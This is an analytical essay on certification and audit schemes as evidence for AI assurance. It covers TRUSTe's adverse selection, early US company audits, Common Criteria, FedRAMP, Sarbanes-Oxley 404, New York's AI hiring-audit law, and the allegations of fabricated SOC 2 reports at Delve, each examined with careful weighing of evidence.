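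*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) explains how even an empty certificate can be profitable. Suppose products are worth anywhere from $0 to $100 to buyers, with values spread evenly, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Without a certifier, every product sells for $50. A certifier then offers all vendors the same certificate for just under $50. If buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, practically every vendor has to pay. Buyers know that nearly every vendor has a certificate, so they still offer $50. The certifier collects almost all the vendors' revenue, and buyers learn almost nothing about the products.

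Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival could attract the better vendors by offering a certificate that distinguishes them from the rest. But competition could also lower standards if vendors look for the certifier most likely to pass them.

Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out in *Certification and Market Transparency* that the monopoly result is also limited to markets where trade would work well without certification and where the certifier cannot charge different prices for different certificates. If good products would otherwise go unsold, an informative certificate creates new sales, and the certifier can take a share of the gains.

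In Lizzeri's model, vendors know their own quality. Celik and Strausz consider vendors who know it only partly, which is more realistic for an AI company whose tool has never run on a particular hospital's scanners. They find that a monopoly certifier will get vendors to reveal everything they know by letting them choose among certificates at different prices, but will do too little testing for facts the vendors don't know. If it offered weak vendors an informative test at a low price, strong vendors would want that test too, and the certifier would have to charge strong vendors less to keep them from choosing it.

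Stahl and Strausz conclude that a certifier is more useful when sellers pay for it than when buyers do. Only sellers with good products find certification worthwhile, so buyers can infer that an uncertified product is bad. They can't infer this when buyers pay, because a missing certificate then means only that nobody ordered one. A certifier paid by buyers also earns more from those who are unsure about quality, so it sets a price that keeps them unsure.

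Stahl and Strausz's model assumes that certifiers tell the truth, so it does not address the main objection to letting sellers pay. Economists have studied that objection in experiments that changed how auditors were chosen and paid. Sellers can also tamper with what the certifier sees. Stahl and Strausz report that Stiftung Warentest, a state-subsidised product tester, used to order its test samples from manufacturers. It began buying products off the shelf after finding that a producer had manipulated the samples.

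### The TRUSTe seal

The TRUSTe privacy seal for websites shows how badly a certificate paid for by the seller can perform. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on their own descriptions of what they did. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware.

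The comparison covered about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe seals untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 0.45, so a user who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal.

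Differences between popular or commercial sites and other sites might explain this result, but the negative association remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and for whether the address ended in .com or .org. Complex sites also have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, but the association persisted, though it was weaker, among sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms.

TRUSTe could have produced this result even if it approved trustworthy applicants more often than untrustworthy ones. Suppose it approved 98% of trustworthy applicants and 70% of untrustworthy ones, giving approval a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If untrustworthy sites were about three times as likely to apply, the ratio for displaying the seal would still be 0.45. Economists call this adverse selection. A hospital that requires the same evidence from every bidder is less exposed to it, because bidders can't choose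 whether to be checked.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. Of four sites that Edelman had singled out, two had left the programme, one was on the membership list by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme.

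The failure rate does little to answer the criticism, because we can't tell from it how many of the rejected applicants were untrustworthy or how many untrustworthy ones passed. The objection to SiteAdvisor is stronger. TRUSTe's rules dealt largely with how sites disclosed and used personal information, and a site could follow them while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. The seal might therefore have been better evidence of compliance with those rules than of general trustworthiness. Edelman responded that users took the seal as a sign of good business practices overall. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* notes that, of the two sites that had left, one had held the seal for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight.

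If users learned quickly from bad experiences, they would ignore such a seal and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that some users never learn, while others learn slowly and still trust the seal because most of its members were once reputable. The membership history is consistent with slow learning. None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its full list in January 2006. But this comparison assumes that sites' behaviour had not changed by the time they were rated.

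A rival privacy seal, BBBOnline, appeared to do better. Of the 287 sampled sites that held it, only 3 (1%) were untrustworthy, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. With so few bad sites, the difference could easily be due to chance. It was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions, and the estimate for complex sites alone was negative but also not significant.

BBBOnline required more of applicants than TRUSTe did. They had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Its maximum fee of $7,000 was slightly lower than TRUSTe's, so the extra burden was mainly work and waiting. A backlog of applications built up, and BBBOnline had issued only 631 seals when Edelman counted them. It later closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined, while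 TRUSTe continued to sell its seal.

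## Older assurance schemes as tests of the claim

BBBOnline demanded more work from websites than TRUSTe did, and it closed while TRUSTe survived. The cost hypothesis predicts this, but the same thing would happen if websites only wanted a badge and chose the easier one to get. Schemes with longer records can help separate these explanations if we work out beforehand what each one predicts.

### Two rival explanations

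The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, interviewed practitioners for a July 2025 report on turning AI assurance into a profession. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*, the interviewees saw too little incentive for companies to adopt assurance without regulation, particularly rules on liability. One of them, who worked on certifying AI audits, thought widespread mandatory auditing was the most direct way to build the profession.

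*Required Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, cites similar public comments. The company Protofect said firms had few incentives to buy outside audits unless the law or their clients required them. Another commenter warned that the market, if it had any effect, would probably reward lax audits. OpenAI disagreed in part, arguing that voluntary commitments should be enough for some matters, such as testing before release.

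Practitioners would gain customers from a mandate, so their support for one is weak evidence that it is necessary. Protofect also mentions clients, whose demands are less binding than a law because they can drop any that cost more than they are worth. If artifacts survive because of mandates, their use should jump when a law takes effect and not extend beyond what the law covers. Higher costs should make little difference as long as somebody enforces the law.

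The other main rival explanation is legitimacy. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because the people around them see such procedures as the mark of a proper organisation. Adopting them brings support and resources even if the work doesn't improve. When the procedures interfere with the work, organisations keep the two separate and avoid looking closely at results.

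Michael Power applied a similar idea to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997), after audits had spread through British hospitals, universities and local government. He argued that auditors often examine whether an organisation has systems for checking itself, and spend much less time on the work those systems are supposed to control. Audits reassure outsiders, and when one misses a problem, people usually call for more auditing.

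Protection from blame works in much the same way for individuals, and might keep a purchasing officer loyal to the usual questionnaire. If this explanation is right, the people most exposed to blame should push hardest for the certificate, bad findings should have little effect on decisions, and a scandal should increase demand. Buyers should also stay with a well-known certificate when a cheaper and equally informative check appears, whereas the cost hypothesis predicts that they will switch.

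### Company audits before 1934

In the United States, companies bought audits for decades before federal law required most of them to. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, used software to extract audit statements from the annual reports of 1,528 public companies. Fewer than 30% of companies hired auditors in 1900, and about 80% did in 1933. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required audited annual reports from companies traded on stock exchanges. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that this requirement raised the audit rate by at most 8 percentage points.

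Earlier researchers reached a similar view with less data. George Benston's 1969 study covered 333 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926 and 508 in 1934. *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1983) drew on historical episodes going back to English merchant guilds of the 11th century.

One theory attributes the demand for audits to the separation between a company's managers and its owners. Investors who cannot see what managers are doing will pay less for shares, so managers have a reason to pay somebody to check the accounts. One audit then serves every investor, which makes it about as reusable as an artifact can be. The theory may not apply everywhere that audits spread. Evans (2003), in *Auditing and Audit Firms in Germany before 1931*, notes that it is offered as an explanation of how independent audits arose in Britain and America,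 and describes the German development as peculiar.

Company audits are the best case for the cost hypothesis, although nobody measured the savings directly. The annual reports show who hired an auditor, but the evidence does not include the fees companies paid or how much checking investors avoided. Many companies bought audits over a long period, so it is reasonable to infer that they found them worth buying.

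Some companies did face outside pressure, however. Federal examiners had inspected railroads since 1906, and from April 1932 the New York Stock Exchange asked companies seeking a listing to commit to annual audits. More than half of the companies in the sample traded there. The exchange's request may account for some of the increase just before 1934, but it came too late to explain the rise over the previous three decades.

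The companies that never adopted audits were substantially larger and more profitable than the ones that did. They also paid dividends more often, and their shares were harder to trade. It is surprising that so many prominent companies went without audits if companies hired auditors mainly to look respectable, because successful companies seemed to have them. A simpler explanation is that companies bought audits when they needed to attract investors who traded often. Respectability is still hard to rule out as a motive, since the biggest companies may have been respectable enough without audits.

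The audits seem to have carried some information. Companies tended to choose auditors who specialised in their industry and had many other clients, and so depended less on any one of them. Bourveau and colleagues found that these qualities mattered at least as much before the SEC existed as afterwards. A company that wanted only a signature would have had little reason to look for them.

Less encouragingly, the audit statements became about 50% longer but more alike around the time of the mandate, with fewer topics specific to one company. Auditors moved from vouching for a company's financial position to giving an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted principles. A lawsuit against the auditor of a fraudulent company had already encouraged them to promise less. Much of this standardisation came from the accounting profession and the stock exchange, so we can't attribute it to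 the law. Standardisation made audits easier to produce and compare, but each one may have revealed less as a result.

The Act may still have helped investors. Bourveau and colleagues found no significant change in the market value or liquidity of companies that the Act forced to buy audits, compared with those that already had them. But Zhao, Li and Xu, in *Does Securities Regulation Matter*, found that share prices became steadier after the Act mainly among companies that had voluntarily disclosed little. Both results could be right, because the Act required disclosure as well as audits, and a company that already had an auditor could still have told its shareholders very little.

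### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. A vendor writes down what its product is supposed to protect against and pays a licensed laboratory to test those claims. A national body then issues a certificate. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise one another's certificates, and the group has since grown to about thirty countries.

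A mid-level evaluation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take a year or more, so a vendor that sells to ten governments saves a lot by going through it only once. The governments also save the work of running the tests themselves.

The arrangement has lasted for more than 25 years, but cost savings are only part of the reason. From 2002, US policy required agencies to buy evaluated products for national security systems, and other governments had their own purchasing rules. These rules explain why a vendor would want a certificate, but not why thirty governments accept each other's certificates when each could have insisted on its own evaluation. Savings are a good explanation for this mutual acceptance, even if compulsion created much of the demand.

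What a buyer can learn from a certificate depends on the claims the vendor chose to have tested. In 2002 Microsoft obtained one for Windows 2000 at level 4 of a seven-level scale, the highest level that all the participating governments recognised. The requirements assumed well-managed, non-hostile users who might at most make casual attempts to get past the security. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successors. The certificate had not covered determined attackers on the internet, so the laboratory may have done its work properly. But a buyer who saw only the level could easily have expected protection against such attackers.

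In 2014 the governments stopped recognising one another's certificates above level 2 unless the evaluation used requirements they had jointly agreed for that type of product. They wanted results that were easier to compare between laboratories. This is evidence against the sufficiency version of the hypothesis, because accepting a foreign certificate was still less work than repeating the evaluation. The evidence is not conclusive, because the new requirements were also supposed to make evaluations faster.

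### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services for US government agencies. Before it began in 2011, each agency vetted services itself, and agencies often interpreted the same rules differently. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, describes the idea as "do once, use many times". A provider pays an independent assessor to examine its service, the government authorises the service, and other agencies can rely on the same file.

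For *Cloud Security* (2024), GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed six agencies and 13 providers about the cost of authorisation. Their estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, but they had calculated costs in different ways, and few had data on what they actually spent. The range is too wide to show whether providers save money. If a separate review for one agency would cost a provider $100,000, a $50,000 authorisation pays for itself with the first agency, but a $2 million one needs twenty agencies to break even.

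Across the 24 largest agencies, the number of FedRAMP authorisations rose by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. But the White House budget office requires agencies to use FedRAMP, so the increase doesn't show whether they would have chosen it. Despite the requirement, nine agencies admitted to using cloud services without a FedRAMP authorisation.

One Microsoft product shows how an authorisation can fail to reflect what reviewers found. GCC High is a set of cloud services for sensitive government data. In 2020 the Justice Department approved it after its own review, and the file went to FedRAMP. According to a 2026 ProPublica investigation, reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers. Over the next three years they spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions without getting what they had asked for. FedRAMP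 ended the review in October 2023.

Microsoft and the Justice Department objected, and a new director reopened the case in 2024. The new team managed to examine only two of the many services in the package. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product anyway on 26 December 2024, mainly because several agencies were already using it. A cover report warned agencies about unknown risks.

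Microsoft maintains that it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. Its representative called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". Reviewers replied that Amazon and Google routinely provided that level of detail.

Cost explains part of this episode. Agencies were allowed to use the product during the review, and removing it would have been expensive. Many also lacked the staff to examine a cloud service themselves, so they relied on the Justice Department's approval. Fear of blame explains another part. ProPublica notes that the Justice Department's chief information officer, who had approved GCC High, would have been the one to answer for a serious breach if FedRAMP never endorsed it. She pressed FedRAMP to finish and, according to two people present, criticised its work in front of Microsoft. She maintains that her department's evaluation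 was rigorous. An authorisation is valuable to an official in that position even if it contains no new information about security.

The payment arrangements may have weakened the evidence. Microsoft hired and paid the firms that assessed GCC High. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two of them, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted to FedRAMP that they could not get the information needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on such concerns confidentially, which suggests it did not expect the official reports to include them all.

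We can't estimate a false-pass rate from one notorious case, and people familiar with FedRAMP considered this one highly unusual, but it shows that a terrible review does not necessarily stop an authorisation. The General Services Administration now says the programme's job is to ensure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. If so, agencies that treat an authorisation as a security verdict are misreading it. FedRAMP also has only about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its smallest in a decade.

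FedRAMP has started to make authorisation much easier to get. Its new process, 20x, began in early 2025 and opened to all providers in June 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) promises "clearer, more measurable, and more reusable evidence". Providers report measured security indicators instead of long written descriptions. The rules also sort services into classes A to D. Class A is a new entry class, and the others replace the old low, moderate and high levels, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

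Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the AI search company Perplexity had become the first to earn a class C certificate under the full new rules. OpenAI's ChatGPT already had one from the pilot phase. Nearly 100 more products had entered the process, including some from Anthropic.

The price is falling while agencies remain under the same duty to use FedRAMP, so if cost had been holding providers back, many more should now apply. This would be an excellent test of the cost hypothesis if the old route were not also closing. FedRAMP will accept no new certifications under it after 11 June 2027 and guarantees existing ones only until the end of 2028. Providers will have to move to 20x whether or not it saves them money, so the number of certificates in 2029 will be weak evidence about the effect of cost. The early applicants are better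 evidence, since they could still have used the old process.

It is too soon to know whether the new evidence is better. Measured indicators could be harder to fudge than prose. But Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* notes that providers will largely define and justify their own security methods, which gives a careless provider more room to choose a flattering one. FedRAMP believes that agencies already use the pilot products widely but, as Will reports, lacks the data to show it.

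### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of public companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud in the accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

When the SEC surveyed companies in 2009, the average cost of meeting both requirements was more than $2 million a year. It is hard to see an equivalent saving, because investors had never inspected companies' internal controls themselves and so the new opinion didn't replace any of their work. They may have gained in other ways, such as through fewer frauds or cheaper capital, but those benefits are much harder to measure than the cost.

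Congress later reduced the number of companies that needed the auditor's opinion. In 2010 it permanently exempted the smallest public companies, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed ones for up to five years. Few exempt companies have bought the opinion voluntarily. Larger companies are still required to buy it and have done so for two decades.

This is the pattern that the mandate explanation predicts. It doesn't refute the cost hypothesis, which doesn't cover legal mandates. Most companies had already bought audits of their accounts before they were required to in 1933, while most small companies declined an audit of their controls as soon as they were allowed to. The same kinds of firms do both audits, so we would not expect this difference from respectability alone.

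The legitimacy explanation accounts better for the law's origin. Legislators responded to a spectacular failure of auditing by requiring more auditing, as Power would have predicted.

An expensive check can still be informative. In the first year, auditors gave roughly one company in six an unfavourable opinion. If those companies really did have worse accounts, the opinions could distinguish between companies in a way that a nearly universal pass cannot.

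### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 shows what can happen to a mandatory artifact when hardly anyone enforces the mandate. Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to get a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum.

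For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for jobs. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell a violation from a legitimate exemption.

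Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although Local Law 144 requires a new audit every year. The law is not yet five years old, but judging by these figures, it is used in far fewer than a quarter of the cases it was written for.

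Employers and job seekers both had reason to avoid it. For employers, the audit fee was probably a smaller worry than the risk of publishing evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. The maximum fine for one continuous violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, so even an employer that saw a 1% chance of paying the maximum would face an expected fine of only $5,475. For job seekers, the documents were hard to find. The students often failed to find them within half an hour, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average, and the reports they did find explained too little to help anyone decide whether to apply.

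Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had instead avoided the law by giving up the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the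 recommended changes, so stricter enforcement could still revive the law.

The published audits are also a poor guide to which tools are fair. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If employers mainly publish good results, readers can learn little from a good result. In the larger and later collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits, each of which contains many ratios.

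Missing data make even the favourable ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could fall under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

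The law let employers that use the same vendor save money by pooling their data for one audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appear to have published results from the same analysis of HireVue's hiring tools. But pooling made audits cheaper by leaving out much of what a job seeker would want to know. Employers set different cut-off scores, so a tool that treats groups equally at one company may not do so at another. In principle, a company could even publish an audit that includes almost no data from its own applicants.

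In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a later attempt to cut the cost, using software that their auditing firm built to streamline compliance. They also warn of problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data, which faster calculation would not fix.

Connecticut's new law borrows from New York's, but from October 2027 it will require notices to applicants and employees rather than a bias audit (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts may still consider an employer's testing if somebody sues for discrimination, so employers have a reason to test but no prescribed method.

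The failure of Local Law 144 fits the cost hypothesis, since the audits created work for employers without saving job seekers any. It also shows that passing a law is not enough to keep an artifact in use. Section 404 cost far more but survived because companies could not quietly decide that it didn't apply to them. The respectability of an audit seems to have mattered little, since most employers were content to go without one.

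### How the explanations compare

These five schemes are not a fair sample. We know about them because governments ran them, companies filed reports or researchers had time to study them. A private scheme that fails after two years may leave no record. Suppose that 100 schemes would have saved work for both sides, but 90 collapsed because they never attracted enough users. Someone who studied the ten survivors would find that each saved work, and might conclude that saving work is enough for a scheme to survive.

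Records can disappear even while people are collecting them. Some New York employers posted their 2024 audit at the same web address as the 2023 one, overwriting the earlier audit. Gerchick and colleagues excluded one report from their data because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. The data on early company audits may also have gaps, since a company that published no annual report could not appear in an archive of annual reports. If such companies were also less likely to hire auditors, the true audit rate before 1934 was lower than 80%.

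Legal mandates also make the comparison difficult, because only the early company audits developed mostly without one. SOC 2 reports, which technology companies buy to reassure customers about data security, are a more recent example that no general law requires. The scores below for the older schemes are judgements about how well each explanation fits the evidence.

| Scheme | Savings for both sides | Mandate | Legitimacy and protection from blame | What the results revealed |
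|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company audits, 1900–1933 | Good fit, though nobody measured the savings | Poor fit: most companies bought audits before the law required them | Weak fit: companies that never bought audits were larger and more profitable | Probably useful, as companies chose auditors with care |
| Common Criteria, since 1998 | Good fit for the sharing of certificates | Partial fit: government purchasing rules create much of the demand | Possible, but little direct evidence | Whether a product met claims that could be very narrow |
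| FedRAMP, since 2011 | Partial fit: agencies reuse reviews, but cost data are poor | Good fit, with some evasion | Good fit in the GCC High case | Unclear: one product passed despite a damning review |
| Section 404, since 2002 | Poor fit: high cost and no clear saving | Good fit: few exempt companies buy the auditor's opinion | Partial fit: explains why scandals led to the law | Potentially a lot, with one company in six failing at first |
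| Local Law 144, since 2023 | Good fit: costly for both sides and little used | Partial fit: the duty had little effect without enforcement | Poor fit: most employers did without the audit | Little, because of selective publication and missing data |

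## SOC 2 reports and what happened when they became cheap

New York's hiring law required an audit that few employers published. By contrast, no general law requires SOC 2 reports, but many technology companies struggle to win large customers without one. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on the controls that a service company uses to protect its customers' data, such as access rules, backups and staff training. Promise Legal's *SOC 2 Compliance Roadmap for Startups (2025)* describes SOC 2 as a security audit standard for service organisations, including cloud and hosting companies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the standard.

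A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, typically six to twelve months according to the compliance blog ComplianceHub.Wiki. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

A Type II report begins with the accountant's opinion, followed by a statement from the company's managers that the report is accurate, a description of the company's systems, and a list of controls with the accountant's test of each one and the result. The company provides the description and may use a template or a consultant to write it. An independent accountant must provide the opinion, the tests and the results, because without them the report would only be self-attestation.

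### How one report replaced many reviews

The AICPA introduced SOC 2 in 2011. Before then, service companies often showed customers a report under an older standard, SAS 70, which covered controls affecting financial accounts. SOC 2 suited companies that kept other businesses' data on their own servers. As with the shared report in the fifty-hospital example, one audit a year could replace most of the separate reviews.

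Customers came to rely heavily on the SOC 2 report. Chio, who heads the software company Coverbase, writes that purchasing teams demand it and that, once a vendor hands it over, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on."

Companies still had to prepare for the audit, which meant writing policies, taking screenshots of settings and collecting logs. Vendors such as Vanta began selling software that connects to a company's cloud accounts, gathers much of this evidence automatically and supplies draft policies. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes a race to the bottom on price and speed, in which Vanta sells an express package for around $5,000.

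A SOC 2 report can become cheaper because software collects the evidence with less labour, or because the accountant examines less of it. Only the second makes the report less informative, but a customer can't easily tell from the finished document which has happened.

### The Delve allegations

Delve was a compliance software company that promised to get clients through audits in days. Its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, left MIT in 2023 to build it, and investors later valued it at $300 million. In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed several hundred clients to say that Delve had exposed their confidential audit reports through a public spreadsheet, and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik replied that a document with links to draft reports had become public through human error, and assured clients that their audits were valid.

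In March 2026, the pseudonymous author DeepDelver published *Delve – Fake Compliance as a Service* (2026), a long investigation based on the leaked files. DeepDelver claimed to work for a former client and to have compared notes with others.

Delve quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000 for SOC 2, and the company bargained it down to $13,000. When the company seemed serious about going to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and offered to include certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard, and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the rest of the package were free, $6,000 would pay only $30 for each hour of testing. According to DeepDelver, the company never got the test, because Delve told it that an automated scan was enough.

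Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leaked files, 493 contained the same sentence about a security product that scans devices automatically. That figure covers only one sentence, so it doesn't show that whole reports were nearly identical. But other passages, including some with odd grammar, also appeared in 492 or 493 of the reports.

The accountants' test results are more troubling. All 259 Type II reports said that the control for responding to security incidents could not be tested because no incidents had occurred, and the same word was missing from that sentence in every report. DeepDelver accepts that 259 companies might have gone without an incident. If each had a 1% chance of one during the period, the chance that none did would be about 7%. But all 259 reports also said that no customer had left. If each company had even a 5% chance of losing a customer, the chance that none did would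 be about 2 in a million.

Some drafts contained the accountant's opinion and test results before the client had supplied a description of its systems. There were similar reports for two apparent test entries in the spreadsheet, which had strings such as "g" and "sdf" in place of a company name. One report had the cover of one audit firm and the licence number of another.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejected the main allegations. The two sides disagree as follows.

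| Allegation | DeepDelver's evidence | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the accountants' conclusions | Drafts contained opinions and test results before clients had filled in their details | Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports |
| Delve supplied fake evidence | The software offered ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place | The minutes were templates for clients to review and change |
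| Identical reports show that nobody did a real audit | Hundreds of reports had the same wording, tests and results | Platforms use standard sets of controls, so overlap is normal |
| The audit firms were certification mills in India with little or no US presence | Company records, addresses and correspondence | The firms were established and accredited, and clients could choose others |
| The software automated very little | Only 14 of its integrations connected to another service | It supported more than 120 automated integrations and subservices |

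Some of this is no longer disputed. Kaushik acknowledged the spreadsheet and the draft reports, and Delve acknowledged supplying templates for minutes and policies. Delve also said that clients received a draft report to edit before the auditors tested their controls. An honest audit can follow that order if the draft leaves the results blank, but the leaked drafts already contained results.

The central question is whether the auditors tested anything before they signed. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports for clients including the payments company Ziina and found the text identical apart from a digital signature. This could happen even if an auditor tested every control, provided the prepared wording was correct each time. But DeepDelver also says that some results were false for its own company, including daily backups, regular board meetings and independent directors. If that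 is true, at least one accountant signed for tests that nobody could have carried out honestly. Anyone with the leaked files can check the shared wording, but the only evidence for the missing backups is the word of an anonymous author.

Delve's position shifted within a few weeks. According to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*, a whistleblower who worked at Delve emerged on 28 March 2026. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik admitted that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to." Delve was removing some auditors from its network, offering active clients free repeat audits and penetration tests, and halting any automation involved in the auditors' work. Kaushik still denied fraud, and alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen its data and used it in a smear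 campaign. This may be true, but how the files got out does not affect whether the reports in them were accurate.

The accusations quickly hurt Delve's business. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported in April that the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, had dropped it from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among the clients that announced moves to rival platforms. Another client, Scape, assured its own customers in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and operated independently of Delve.

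IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could also be liable for them. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* connects Delve to a data breach at Mercor, which supplies data to several AI companies and faced five lawsuits within a week. One, a class action filed on 1 April 2026, accuses Mercor of failing to maintain basic cybersecurity protections. Captain Compliance blames fraudulent audits, but it sells compliance services, and a breach after a bad audit doesn't prove that a good audit would have prevented it.

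### Why a poor report could go unnoticed

Vendors normally show SOC 2 reports to customers in confidence, so a customer with one report could not know that hundreds of others contained the same test results. The reports could be compared only after a leak. Even then, the copying was hard to see because company names and logos of different sizes pushed the text onto different pages, so DeepDelver had to search the files by computer.

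DeepDelver recalls that quite a few large corporate customers never opened the report or the vendor's public security page and just ticked an internal box. A vendor wants a clean report because it helps close a sale, and a purchasing officer needs one to complete the file, so neither gains much in the short term from an accountant who finds problems. The software company and the audit firm also earn more by passing a client quickly than by arguing with it at length.

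Passing a SOC 2 audit through Delve took about 4 hours of company time plus 2 hours per employee, or 44 hours for a company with 20 employees. When DeepDelver's company later did the work properly, it took more than 200 hours. If customers treat both reports alike, the company that did the extra work gains nothing from it. Sellers of good cars face the same problem in Akerlof's market for lemons.

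The audits were apparently even cheaper. DeepDelver contacted an auditor that Delve used for ISO 27001 and, after some haggling, got an offer to arrange both that audit and a SOC 2 audit for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, this would buy under 20 hours of work across both audits, which would leave the accountant very little time to discover that a board had never met.

But some customers did check, by sending questionnaires and asking for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. Delve's software answered about 70% of one questionnaire, partly by repeating claims from reusable policies that the company had adopted but did not follow. The company could not back up these answers, and it lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work. The answers were supposed to be separate evidence, but they repeated the policies' false claims, which came to light only when a customer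 asked for proof.

### Templates and fabrication

Delve is right that shared wording is normal. If two companies both back up their data every night, the same sentence can describe both. Standard wording also helps careful readers, who can skip the familiar parts and look for exceptions. But a test result is supposed to depend on what the accountant found at that company. If somebody writes "no exceptions noted" before the test and nobody changes it afterwards, adequate and inadequate companies are both certain to pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the report provides no evidence of security.

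Lovable's report used Delve's standard description, including its grammatical errors, but a different audit firm, Prescient Assurance, signed it. DeepDelver found that the opinion, tests and results appeared specific to Lovable, so a customer could learn something from them even though much of the surrounding text was boilerplate.

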